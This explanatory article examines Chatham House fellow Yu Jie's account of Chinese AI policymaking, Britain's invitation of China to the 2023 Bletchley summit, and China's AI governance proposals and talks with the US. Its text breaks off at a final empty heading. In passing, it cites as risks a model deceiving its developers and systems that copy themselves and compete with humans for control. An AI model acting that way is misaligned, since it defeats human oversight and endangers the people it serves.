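# Yu Jie on China's role in international AI governance and AI safety summits

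## Yu Jie's account of how China makes AI policy

Yu Jie is a senior research fellow on China at Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London. She studies how China's domestic politics and economy shape its foreign policy. According to her staff profile, Chatham House's *Yu Jie*, she was a management consultant at Roland Berger, where she worked on European investments by Chinese state-owned companies, and then headed China Foresight at LSE IDEAS, the London School of Economics' foreign policy think tank, for seven years. According to Global Outlook's *Yu Jie*, an undated biography, she has testified to the House of Commons committees on foreign affairs and international trade, and advises the Silk Road Fund, a Chinese state investment fund. The exiled dissident writer Yu Jie is a different person.

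Yu's documented remarks on AI mostly concern how Beijing makes AI policy at home. They also bear on China's role in international AI governance, because she thinks domestic considerations largely decide what China does abroad. In *China 'under siege'*, a research paper on how Beijing sees the US, Yu (2024) ranked domestic politics, long-term prosperity and national survival above American containment as influences on China's US policy. China is one of the leading developers of AI and has its own ideas about how the world should regulate it, so her view is relevant to three questions for Western governments: whether Britain was right to invite China to the AI Safety Summit, the meeting on the risks of advanced AI that it hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023; what Beijing wants from global AI rules; and whether Western governments can usefully engage Beijing on AI risk, through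 official talks or joint work, while some of them restrict its access to technology.

Yu Jie made her fullest remarks on AI on 9 April 2026 at Chatham House's *Same engine, new fuel?* (2026), a public panel on China's economic model with her colleagues James Kynge and David Lubin. Her signed article on China's Five-Year Plan covers some of the same topics. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026), which the Hoover Institution (2026) lists under her name, comments on a Chinese white paper that puts the UN at the centre of international governance, but does not discuss AI. A limited web search found nothing by her on the AI Safety Summit and no parliamentary evidence from her on AI. She may have commented elsewhere, because the search did not cover newspaper archives or her views on the Global AI Governance Initiative, the principles for international AI rules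 that Xi Jinping announced in October 2023.

### AI in the Five-Year Plan

China's Five-Year Plans set out how the Communist Party leadership intends to steer the economy. The leadership published its framework for the fifteenth plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, in October 2025, and the National People's Congress, the legislature, approved the plan the following March. In *China's Five-Year Plan bets on a risky new direction*, Yu (2025) called the framework a clear break with every plan since 1978. Those plans put nominal growth first, she wrote, while this one gives economic security equal weight with prosperity because Beijing has long worried about depending on foreign suppliers of semiconductors and aircraft engines. She read the framework's reference to withstanding "even dangerous storms" as a reflection of Donald Trump's tariff war.

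The previous plan aimed at breakthroughs in AI, robotics and quantum computing. Beijing now expects companies to turn those gains into high-end manufacturing on a large scale. The AI Plus policy extends this approach to the rest of the economy by building AI into manufacturing, services and public administration. Kynge told the April panel that the target is AI in 90 per cent of six sectors, and that 67 per cent of industrial enterprises already use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks rather than only answer questions. Chatham House's *China’s Five Year Plan commits to economic resilience* (2026) mentions another target, for digital industries to make up 12.5 per cent of GDP.

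Yu's main doubt about the plan concerns jobs. She wrote that AI Plus may create work for engineers, data specialists and content creators, but that many young people trained for property and services, where jobs are disappearing. At the panel she said that China is losing office jobs while factories, especially in the south, cannot find enough highly skilled workers. Many parents in their sixties, she said, have generous pensions and would rather support an only child at home than see that child suffer in a factory. By her count, four of the plan's 18 chapters dealt with algorithms, the digital economy and AI, and another dealt with adapting education to AI. She inferred from this that officials already expect heavy job losses. In her article she warned that if hardship continues, inequality and young people's frustration could threaten the party's authority.

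The dangers in Yu's account are unemployment, unrest and dependence on foreign suppliers. Her account does not include systems that escape human control, but the panel's subject was the economy, so this does not show that Beijing ignores such risks. When Ben Bland, the chair, asked whether autonomous systems might reduce the party's control, James Kynge answered, not Yu. Kynge said officials were beginning to worry, and cited their warnings about OpenClaw, an Austrian developer's AI agent that had become a craze in China. He thought Beijing's general attitude was still to "let it rip". Kynge also took a question about Chinese equivalents of a model that the American company Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its power. He could think of no comparable situation in China.

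### Influence from below

Yu says people wrongly assume that China's central government leads everything. In the Chatham House transcript, an Oxford doctoral student asks the panel about the long-term effects of Chinese AI companies depending more on state money and Western ones more on private investors. Yu replies that AI and other new technologies move fast and officials have little experience of them, so the companies become "a de facto decision-maker". The leading firms approach the government for extra funding. Once a firm is big enough, officials invite it into policymaking, and when they next hand out money they turn to the firms they know.

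Yu's example was an unnamed robotics company in Hangzhou that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had visited. She said its chair now sits on a national board on humanoid robot policy. The example shows that a successful founder can join a policy body, but not that the founder changed any of its decisions. Yu gave no second example, though she said she had a paper on the allocation of innovation funding about to appear.

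The Chinese state deals with AI companies as an investor, regulator and customer, and her claim holds up better for some of these roles than for others. As an investor, the state often works with private firms without taking control of them, which leaves founders some room to bargain. But it also invests through government guidance funds, which are state-owned and finance the innovation side of industrial policy. In *Financing Technological Innovation in China*, Li and Ban call this approach dirigiste, or state-directed, and distinguish the funds from government-owned venture capital in Europe and South Korea. A company can lobby such a fund, but the state decides the fund's purpose beforehand.

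The money also goes to little-known companies. According to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, Beijing has actively promoted the industry since it designated AI a strategic technology in 2017, and has recently given priority to early-stage companies, which have had little time to become well known. The same article reports that roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies dissolved or deregistered within two years. Yu's mechanism may well describe the few that survive and grow large, but it is hard to imagine the rest influencing national policy.

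The limits of company power are clearest in regulation. Kynge recalled at the panel that in 2020 Chinese regulators cancelled the share offering of Ant Group, the financial affiliate of the internet company Alibaba, at the last moment, and cracked down on other big internet platforms around the same time. These firms were as large and well connected as any in the country. Yu did not discuss government procurement, but AI Plus extends to public administration, which gives government bodies a reason to buy AI on a large scale. Companies that depend on those contracts have an interest in meeting officials' requests, though officials who rely on the companies for expertise may base those requests on what the companies can build.

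Yu's earlier writing also complicates the claim. In her 2025 article, she explained the framework's phrase "new national system" as even stronger central control over how resources and capital reach strategic sectors. A year earlier, in *China 'under siege'*, she described state-led innovation as deeply embedded in Xi's pursuit of scientific self-reliance, and reported that some Chinese experts wanted a better balance between state-owned and private companies in AI, quantum computing and semiconductors. In a report, the political scientist Tai Ming Cheung (2025) likewise calls China's innovation model "authoritarian" and "mobilizational", which means the initiative comes from the top.

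The two descriptions can both be right if they concern different decisions. The leadership chooses the sectors and sets aside the money, and within each sector, firms that understand the technology have considerable influence over who receives the money and on what terms. This is an inference from Yu's account, and she did not put it that way at the panel. This reading makes her claim narrower than it first sounds, but more plausible.

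Company executives' influence on policy probably does not extend to diplomacy. In her 2024 paper, Yu writes that foreign policy has become more centralised under Xi. She says that Xi and his lieutenants in the politburo, the party's top decision-making body, make the decisions, and that the Central Foreign Affairs Commission is the chief coordinator. She finds that outside experts still influence the results, but she lists only scholars at leading universities and institutes, retired senior diplomats and former military officers, and not company executives. A founder who helps to write policy on humanoid robots may therefore have no say in what Chinese diplomats propose on AI at the UN, and a Western government would learn only part of China's negotiating position from Chinese companies.

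### Promotion and publicity

Yu also attributed part of China's AI boom to the political ambitions of provincial officials. An audience member had asked how China's decentralised economy would affect the spread of AI. Kynge said that companies adopt AI because their rivals do. He said that Chinese use of tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, had grown a thousandfold in two years, including a 40 per cent rise between December 2025 and March 2026. Yu agreed that there was a boom, but said that every major Chinese policy initiative begins as a political campaign. The Communist Party holds its 21st Congress in October 2027, and provincial party secretaries and governors who hope to enter the politburo need a record to show. Growth in their province and investment in high technology both count towards that record. Yu described joining the "AI bandwagon" as a "political mission"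 for these officials.

She named no official whose career had depended on AI, so this is an argument from incentives. It is plausible, and a detail in her article on the Five-Year Plan fits it. She discussed "involution", the Chinese term for competition so fierce that it ends in price wars, oversupply and state bank bailouts, and noted that the framework advises provinces not to duplicate one another's industries. Leaders would have little reason to give that advice unless provinces tended to chase the same sectors. If she is right, some of the adoption that Kynge saw on his travels reflects what local leaders want Beijing to see, and figures for AI use overstate how much good the technology is doing. The growth in tokens is harder to explain this way, because someone has to run the models to produce them.

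Yu said ordinary people in China mostly welcome AI. When Bland asked whether Chinese consumers and businesses were more open to it than people in Britain, who might worry about privacy, she said acceptance of new technology was probably much higher in China. She traced this to the 1950s, and said science has been the surest route to a job since then. Her mother, a pensioner of about 70, had tried to explain to her how OpenClaw works. Yu also attributed the acceptance partly to official messaging. The government presents AI as making life convenient and business efficient, and people talk less about intrusions on privacy or how much data the state can collect on an individual.

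Yu cited no survey for this, and Kynge, who had returned from China the week before, was amazed at how many people there were worried about AI, above all about jobs for the young. The two accounts are compatible, since someone can enjoy an AI agent and still fear for a child's career. The silence she describes on privacy is also partial, since the official warnings about OpenClaw that Kynge mentioned concerned how easily hackers could reach users' personal data. Officials will evidently raise data protection in public when the software is foreign and the threat comes from hackers. The state's own data collection, which Yu singled out, is a more delicate subject.

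### Export controls

Near the end of the panel, Bland read out a question about whether US export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China had failed. Kynge said they had "completely failed". Yu instead called them an "accelerator" for China's development of its own semiconductors. She added that China's roads, water supply and cheap electricity had also helped its chip industry.

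Her 2024 paper partly supports this. It says that Beijing intensified its push for self-reliance in response to the restrictions of the Trump and Biden administrations, but also that US sanctions had "severely disrupted" China's efforts to become self-reliant in technology. Both can be true, because controls can make a government more determined to build chips while making the chips harder to build. In April 2026 she described only the first effect, and she did not say whether she thinks the second has ended.

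It is also hard to know how much the controls sped up China's progress, because its push for technological self-reliance was already under way. Yu says Beijing had promoted self-reliance for at least a decade by 2024. At another panel, Chatham House's *What is China’s Vision for a New World Order?*, Kynge dated the policy back at least 25 years and pointed to Made in China 2025, a 2015 plan for domestic companies to dominate key industries.

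The best-documented case of acceleration is in software. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises an analysis by John Bansemer and Kyle Miller of R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 came close to the best American models at a much lower cost. Bansemer and Miller think that export controls forced DeepSeek to work more efficiently, for example in how it managed memory, and that the shortage of computing power probably prompted some of its innovations. This supports the general idea that scarcity spurs invention, but it is only weak evidence about chips, which were Yu's subject. The panel's evidence on chips came from Kynge, who said that Huawei links thousands of its own chips into a single cluster. He said the latest cluster has 15,000 chips and outperforms a comparable system from Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips.

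Yet Chinese developers are still short of computing power. In the same month as the panel, Foreign Policy's *China Doesn’t Always Win When the U.S. Loses* (2026) reported that China's AI boom was driving a shortage, and Kynge told the audience that one Chinese company had raised its price per token by 50 per cent. He blamed demand from AI agents and did not connect the shortage with the controls. But a company that cannot freely buy Nvidia's best chips has fewer ways to relieve a shortage. The ways Kynge listed were buying banned chips from a market in Tianjin and using data centres abroad, in places such as Johor Bahru in Malaysia. Companies would hardly go to that trouble if Chinese chips were plentiful and good enough.

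Beijing's own conduct also suggests that domestic chips do not yet meet Chinese developers' needs. A bulletin from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes Chinese leaders pressing AI developers to use domestic hardware, which would be unnecessary if developers already preferred it (USCC 2026). The bulletin also notes accusations that several leading Chinese labs rely on distillation, the training of one model on the output of another. On this evidence, Yu is right that the controls strengthened China's drive to make its own chips, but Kynge goes too far in calling them a complete failure, because in the spring of 2026 that drive had not yet given Chinese developers all the computing power they wanted.

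## Whether Britain should have invited China to the 2023 AI Safety Summit

The British government confirmed in September 2023 that it had invited China to the AI Safety Summit, a week after news broke that police had arrested a Conservative parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing, which he denied. According to HuffPost UK, some Conservative MPs wanted the government to label China a threat, and the former party leader Iain Duncan Smith said China should stay away because it was not part of the "free world". James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, said Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI while excluding a leading AI nation.

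The dispute resumed in October. On 17 October the US tightened its export controls on advanced chips, and the next day Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. Former prime minister Liz Truss wrote to her successor, Rishi Sunak, asking him to reconsider the invitation. *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) quotes Sunak's speech of 26 October, in which he said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" unless governments were at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. His deputy, Oliver Dowden, had by then confirmed that Beijing had accepted, but *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* (The Independent, 2023) reported that Sunak could not say with "100% certainty" that Chinese officials would come.

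### Two days at Bletchley Park

China attended the summit. Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session on 1 November and shared the stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. According to *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the delegation promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative and called for cooperation on safety and a larger role for developing countries.

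Bill Drexel, a researcher at the US think tank Center for a New American Security, thought Wu's speech hinted at the quarrel with Washington. He told Henshall that Wu had defended the open release of AI models, from which China benefits. Wu also said that all nations have the right to develop and use AI, which Drexel took as a reference to the export controls. Xinhua's report mentions neither remark.

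The same day, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the US, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. They affirmed that AI poses risks and promised to work together to identify and reduce them.

China's part in the second day is less clear. Sunak chaired a smaller meeting of what Britain called "like-minded" governments. Britain did not list China among them, and Wu was not in the group photograph. When a journalist asked Sunak why China had been left out, he did not answer directly. The Chinese science ministry said the next day that Wu had attended, and told reporters to ask the British about the arrangements. Both accounts may be true, because Britain could have let Wu into the meeting but kept him out of the publicity. Dowden had said on the first day that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions. Wu was also junior to the other participants, so protocol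 may be part of the explanation.

The second day produced an agreement on testing advanced AI models. Cuéllar (2023) wrote in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* that China signed it. He was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank that had helped Britain with the summit. But he was probably mistaken, because journalists reported at the time that China had not agreed to the testing proposal. The Chinese ministry declined to say why. Cuéllar also wrote that 28 governments backed the testing commitment. The same number of countries agreed the Bletchley Declaration, so he may have confused the two documents.

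### The arguments for and against

The case for inviting China had four premises: the risks of advanced AI cross borders, governments can't manage those risks if they exclude a leading AI power, they can discuss safety without sharing technology, and China's presence would give the summit weight. Critics had an answer to each premise, though some answers were better than others.

Ministers had good reason to say that the risks cross borders. Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, said in City A.M.'s *UK minister*, published in the week of the summit, that it would not be safe for China to have one method of ensuring safety and the rest of the world another. Leading scientists agreed. Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) describes a meeting that October at Ditchley Park in England, where Chinese and Western researchers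 jointly called for research and policies to prevent unacceptable risks from advanced AI.

Truss objected that Beijing had a "fundamentally different attitude" to AI from the West. If she was right, a danger to both sides might not give them a common interest. She was clearly right about some uses of AI. Sihao Huang, an Oxford researcher, told Henshall that China uses its advanced work on computer vision for surveillance at home, perhaps contrary to values it endorses in international agreements. Singer (2024) supports the invitation in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* but notes that Chinese law requires AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values". Yet neither difference gives Beijing a reason to want terrorists to build a biological weapon with AI or a powerful model to deceive its developers. Singer gives these as examples of dangers every government would want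 to avoid, and they are much closer to Britain's agenda for the summit than surveillance or free expression.

The claim that nobody can manage these risks without China was easier to challenge in 2023 than it is now. Jeffrey Ding, a professor at George Washington University, told Henshall that China and the US were the two major players in developing some of the most advanced models. But he also said that ErnieBot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, was less capable than ChatGPT, which sometimes outperformed it even in Chinese. A critic could have concluded that the US and its allies should write the rules among themselves and use export controls to keep China behind. That argument became weaker when DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones only 14 months after the summit.

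A harder question was whether China would keep its word. Truss wrote that nobody expected it to abide by what the summit agreed, Horsfall recounts in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*. Drexel said American diplomats had a similar complaint. They try to treat climate change, space debris and biological risks as common concerns, but feel that China subordinates all of them to its rivalry with the US. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, pointed instead to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the US and the Soviet Union both supported despite their hostility.

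Trager's example shows that enemies can make a useful agreement, but an agreement on AI would be harder to reach. The 1968 treaty mainly stopped other countries from acquiring weapons that the superpowers already had, while strict rules on advanced AI would restrict the leading powers' own companies. Truss's doubt would therefore be a serious reason not to rely on a Chinese promise to limit AI development, but it is a weaker reason not to invite China, because Sunak claimed only that governments had to try.

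Berry told City A.M. that the summit would not discuss advances in AI, which Britain would want to share only with its allies. The spying case had made MPs wary. UK Parliament (2023) records a question of 19 September asking how the science department had assessed the invitation's effect on national security. But it is hard to see what secrets a Chinese delegate could have picked up from speeches and a negotiated statement. Joint technical work would be riskier, and Singer advises Britain to check that any technical exchange on safety does not inadvertently improve China's AI. Berry did not mention that Britain could keep technology off the agenda but could not stop Wu from alluding to the chip restrictions in a speech about safety.

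The last premise, about the summit's weight, had support well before the event. In August, O'Callaghan (2023) reported in *Rishi Sunak told success of global AI summit rests on China's attendance* that an AI expert thought success depended largely on whether China came. Assessments after the summit were similar. Gill noted in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* that Elon Musk had called China's involvement "essential". One of several Oxford researchers whose views appear in *The UK AI Safety Summit* (Tasioulas, Thomaz and colleagues, 2024) thought China's inclusion was perhaps the summit's biggest achievement.

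But the invitation also gave Beijing prestige. Duncan Smith had said that engaging China "only makes us look weak", and Chinese state media treated the invitation as a compliment. China Daily's editorial *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023) had warned Britain in September against anything less than full participation. On the eve of the summit, Global Times' *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023) quoted Chinese observers making the point in its title. This was a small drawback, but weight is also the least important of the four premises, because a well-attended summit raises the host's standing whether or not it makes AI any safer.

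### Chatham House's advice

Two days before the summit, Yu Jie's institute, Chatham House, published *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023), which supported the invitation but urged caution. There is no evidence that she wrote this comment, so it is best read as the institute's view and not as hers.

Chatham House acknowledged that the invitation seemed to contradict British policy. The government's 2023 review of foreign and security policy had called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge". Britain had also kept the Chinese company Huawei out of its 5G network, and had joined its allies in blaming Chinese state-backed hackers for the 2021 attack on Microsoft Exchange, an email system. But the same review left room for constructive relations, depending on China's choices, and Chatham House thought the invitation fitted that approach. It argued that China mattered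 because of its AI capabilities and because its detailed regulations would have effects beyond its borders. China had also deployed AI in ways that illustrated both the technology's potential and its risks. Chatham House added that China's presence would help Britain assert itself in AI governance, since several leaders of the G7, the group of large advanced economies, looked likely to stay away.

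Chatham House advised Britain to "play the long game" by persuading doubters at home and among its allies that China's involvement was important, while taking care over the risks. This advice was sensible but rather vague, because Chatham House did not say which subjects Britain should keep from China or what it should ask for in return for a seat. The arrangements at Bletchley Park were one possible answer. China joined the general discussion and the Bletchley Declaration, and Britain presented the talks on testing as a matter for like-minded governments. Chatham House also said Britain might be able to mediate, which was optimistic because the main dispute was over American chips and Britain had no power to relax the US controls.

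### What a vice-minister could promise

Yu Jie has made no known statement on the invitation, but one can infer from her account of Chinese policymaking that Wu could commit China to very little on his own authority. In *China's new scientists*, published that July, Yu (2023) described a new Central Science and Technology Commission directly under the politburo, with authority over Wu's ministry. She also wrote that Xi had blurred the line between government and party policy. In the paper's conclusion, on the Chatham House website, she questioned the hope that scientists who had risen to the politburo would be easier for the West to work with, and said that part of their task was to promote China's norms abroad. If even they work to Xi's agenda, a vice-minister two levels down had less freedom still. Wu could present a settled position and sign a text his superiors had approved, but he probably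 could not accept a new proposal on testing during the talks. Ministers from other countries also travel with instructions, so the difference is one of degree. China's signature is more informative for the same reason, since Wu would hardly have signed without approval from above.

### What attendance achieved

Britain got China to sign the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding set of shared principles. It does not oblige signatories to test a model before release or let outsiders inspect one. Sunak told reporters that some people had said Britain should not invite China and others that it would never get an agreement with China, and that "both were wrong". He had a point about the second group, but a statement without obligations is easy to agree to. The testing agreement would have been a better guide to what Beijing would accept. But Britain had presented the meeting on that agreement as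 one for like-minded countries, so it is unclear whether China refused to join or Britain never seriously sought its support.

Singer calls the invitation "politically challenging but ultimately correct". He points out that Chinese leaders have since praised the summit, and that concern about catastrophic risks has grown in China's AI community. The summit may have encouraged this concern, which had begun earlier. The scientists had met at Ditchley Park before the summit, and a paper of 26 October, co-authored by Chinese academics including Andrew Yao, one of China's most famous computer scientists, had called for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel suspected that officials had cleared that paper in advance. He thought this might mean they were worried about the risks, but that talking about safety might also give China time to develop its own AI.

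China's attendance did nothing to settle its larger conflict with the US. Drexel said that anyone who thought the summit was bringing the two countries together on AI would "miss the forest for the trees", given the extent of Washington's chip restrictions. Even so, Britain was right to invite China. Truss wanted Britain to work with its allies, but they already had the G7, which published a code of conduct for AI developers in the same week. A summit without China would have largely duplicated that work, and Britain would have avoided little except a row in its governing party.

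## What China wants from global AI rules, and what engagement has achieved

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Wu Zhaohui promoted it at Bletchley Park two weeks later, and China's later proposals mostly build on it.

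### What the Initiative contains

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, makes eleven proposals, several of which concern safety. China calls for a system of testing and assessment based on levels of risk, and wants developers to make AI more predictable and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It also asks governments to work together against misuse by terrorists and criminals, and urges major powers to be prudent with military AI. Most of the governments at Bletchley Park could have accepted these proposals. But the text does not specify who would do the testing, which risks would be unacceptable, or what would happen to a company whose model failed.

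China's demands for access to technology are more pointed. It says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or "social system", and AI should be available on open-source terms, so that anyone can use and adapt it. It opposes both "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and disruption of the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The text names no country, but these objections fairly describe how Beijing sees the US export controls.

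The US had tightened those controls the day before Xi's speech, but the timing is weak evidence that the Initiative was a reply. Officials are unlikely to have written eleven proposals overnight, and the complaint was already old, since Washington had imposed its first sweeping controls on advanced chips a year earlier.

Other proposals concern status and sovereignty. China wants developing countries to have more of a voice, and supports UN discussions on setting up an international institution to govern AI. It opposes the use of AI to manipulate public opinion or to interfere in another country's "social systems and social order". Western governments also complain about foreign disinformation, but a one-party state could apply China's wording to ordinary criticism of its rule.

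The Initiative also calls for decisions by consensus, a "gradual approach" and full respect for differences between countries' policies. An institution that worked this way could not easily impose a safety rule on China or any other country that opposed it.

### The UN track and the invited summits

China took the Initiative to the UN within a week, as the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) records. The General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March 2024 and a Chinese one on helping developing countries build AI capacity that July. Both passed by consensus, which was easier because neither was binding.

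The General Assembly then created a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue's first session, in Geneva in the summer of 2026, was open to all 193 member states, which could draw on the panel's first report. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a busy six weeks that included both this session and a G7 summit at Évian in France, where leaders included AI executives in their discussions.

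UN talks suit Beijing better than a summit like Bletchley, for reasons that have little to do with safety. At the UN, no host can leave China out of a session or a group photograph. Member states set the terms of the talks, and most of them are developing countries, which China claims to champion.

The host of an invitation-only summit chooses the guests and largely controls the agenda. This helps with safety, because the host can focus on a few severe dangers and invite the governments and companies that build the most advanced models. Most of the 193 governments at the UN have no such companies and understandably want to discuss access to AI. But the summits have been no better than the UN at producing binding obligations. The Bletchley Declaration was voluntary, and General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations.

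China has taken part in the summits. At the one France hosted in February 2025, it signed the declaration that the US and Britain refused to sign. Beijing seems willing to join any forum where it can make its case without committing to much.

### From action plan to organisation

In July 2025 China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. The plan has 13 points and is more practical than the Initiative. On safety, it proposes that countries assess risks promptly, share information about threats and develop an emergency response. It also backs the UN panel and dialogue. But most of the points are about spreading AI, through computing infrastructure, data supply, use in industry and help for poorer countries. Three days earlier the Trump administration had published its own action plan, which included countering Chinese influence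 in international governance bodies.

At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports that he warned the delegates, many of them from developing countries, of an AI "monopoly". A year later the proposal became a treaty. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, writes that 29 states signed it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, at China's invitation and with UN secretary-general António Guterres present.

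Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. That makes 37 members, mostly from Asia, Africa and Latin America, with a few from Europe. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), describes all 29 original signatories as countries of the Global South, so neither the US nor Britain was among them.

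It is less clear what WAICO can require of its members. SESEC reported after the signing that the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance, though its headquarters will be in Shanghai. Among the benefits on offer, *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, mentions 5,000 training places for developing countries, and Outlook Business lists research partnerships and the sharing of open-source models. WAICO could provide these without the power to inspect laboratories or block model releases, so for now it looks more like a development agency than a regulator.

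In a speech in Shanghai the day after the signing, quoted in Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), Xi said AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not a solo by one country. He promised cooperation through WAICO across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. He also warned against stretching the idea of national security to put one country's interests above everyone else's, which repeated the 2023 complaint about coercive measures in politer language.

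WAICO is somewhat inconsistent with China's complaint about exclusive groups, because China founded it in one of its own cities with countries it had invited. But other countries have been able to join since, and Guterres would probably have stayed away if he had thought it threatened the UN's own work. Still, Beijing already had a UN dialogue open to every country, and WAICO adds a forum where China is the host and the main donor.

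### Beijing's motives

The best evidence that Beijing takes severe AI risks seriously, and is not just using the language of safety to gain technology and influence, comes from documents that China did not write to impress foreigners. In 2024 a national standards committee issued an AI safety framework that lists, among possible future dangers, systems that acquire resources on their own, copy themselves and compete with humans for control. Its main audience was Chinese developers and officials, so it could win China little diplomatic credit. Yu's remarks on the economy did not mention the danger of such systems.

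Xi has personally endorsed human control of AI more than once. In November 2024 he and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), he urged the US to work with China on AI security and to keep the technology under human control. Such statements are easy to make, but a government that thought the danger imaginary would have little reason to keep making them to the US, the one country that could hold it to them.

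The evidence for the more cynical view comes from China's proposals and spending. The Initiative is specific about supply chains but vague about testing. WAICO offers training and models to countries that may then grow used to Chinese technology and standards. Magliveras sees the wider contest as open antagonism between the US and China, reminiscent of the Cold War, in which becoming the world's "norms-setter" on AI would be a considerable achievement. Yu's remark about politburo scientists promoting China's norms abroad fits the cynical view, as does Bill Drexel's suspicion that talk of safety buys time.

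These motives can coexist. A government can fear losing control of a powerful model and still want Nvidia's chips to build one. It is harder to tell which aim China would give up if they clashed, because it has not yet had to choose. No international agreement has required it to restrain its leading companies. So far access and status seem to come first. The most specific language in the Initiative is about them, as is most of what WAICO offers, and WAICO's members are mostly countries that could do little about the risks of the most advanced models.

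That order of priorities also fits Yu's account of a leadership preoccupied with jobs, unrest and dependence on foreign suppliers, although this is an inference because she was describing economic policy, not AI diplomacy. Beijing is not unusual in mixing safety with national advantage. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September 2026 he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

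### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Engagement has gone furthest between the United States and China, the two governments with the most reason to distrust each other. Their officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but did not hold a second round under Biden. The two governments took up AI again in 2026 as part of a broader improvement in relations between Trump and Xi. Shortly before the two leaders' September summit, the two sides discussed AI during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described these exchanges as candid and constructive.

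At the summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026". The White House also called AI "super intelligence", because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake.

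*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese version, which keeps the term AI but is otherwise almost identical. The difference in terms is probably harmless. More seriously, the sentence announcing the channel does not define what counts as an incident in either version.

On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described the dialogue's aims more fully. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and he wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. These aims go well beyond what China agreed to in 2023, when it stayed out of the testing agreement at Bletchley Park, though exchanging advice on testing is much easier than letting someone else test your models.

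Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety and had discussed superintelligence without defining it. According to EconoTimes, Trump said the same day that the US opposed global regulation of AI, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the agreement. The two reports are compatible if the guardrails are a loose understanding between the two governments, but in that case they may have little effect.

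It is also unclear whether officials held the promised November exchange separately. The Korea Times thought the White House was probably referring to the leaders' own meeting. If so, the dialogue's first session since September was one item in an hour-long conversation that also covered trade and Iran (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

The talks have not eased the dispute over chips. BigGo Finance reported that the US tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, and Ng describes new friction over them. China has kept talking without getting any relief from the restrictions, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who feared that Beijing would trade safety talks for access to technology.

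Ten days before the Shenzhen meeting, six countries and ten companies had signed French President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. China did not sign it. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

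China's absence is weak evidence that it would reject any agreement that might let outsiders look at its models. Only six countries signed the text, and the US, Google and Meta did not sign it either.

### Whether limited talks are worth having

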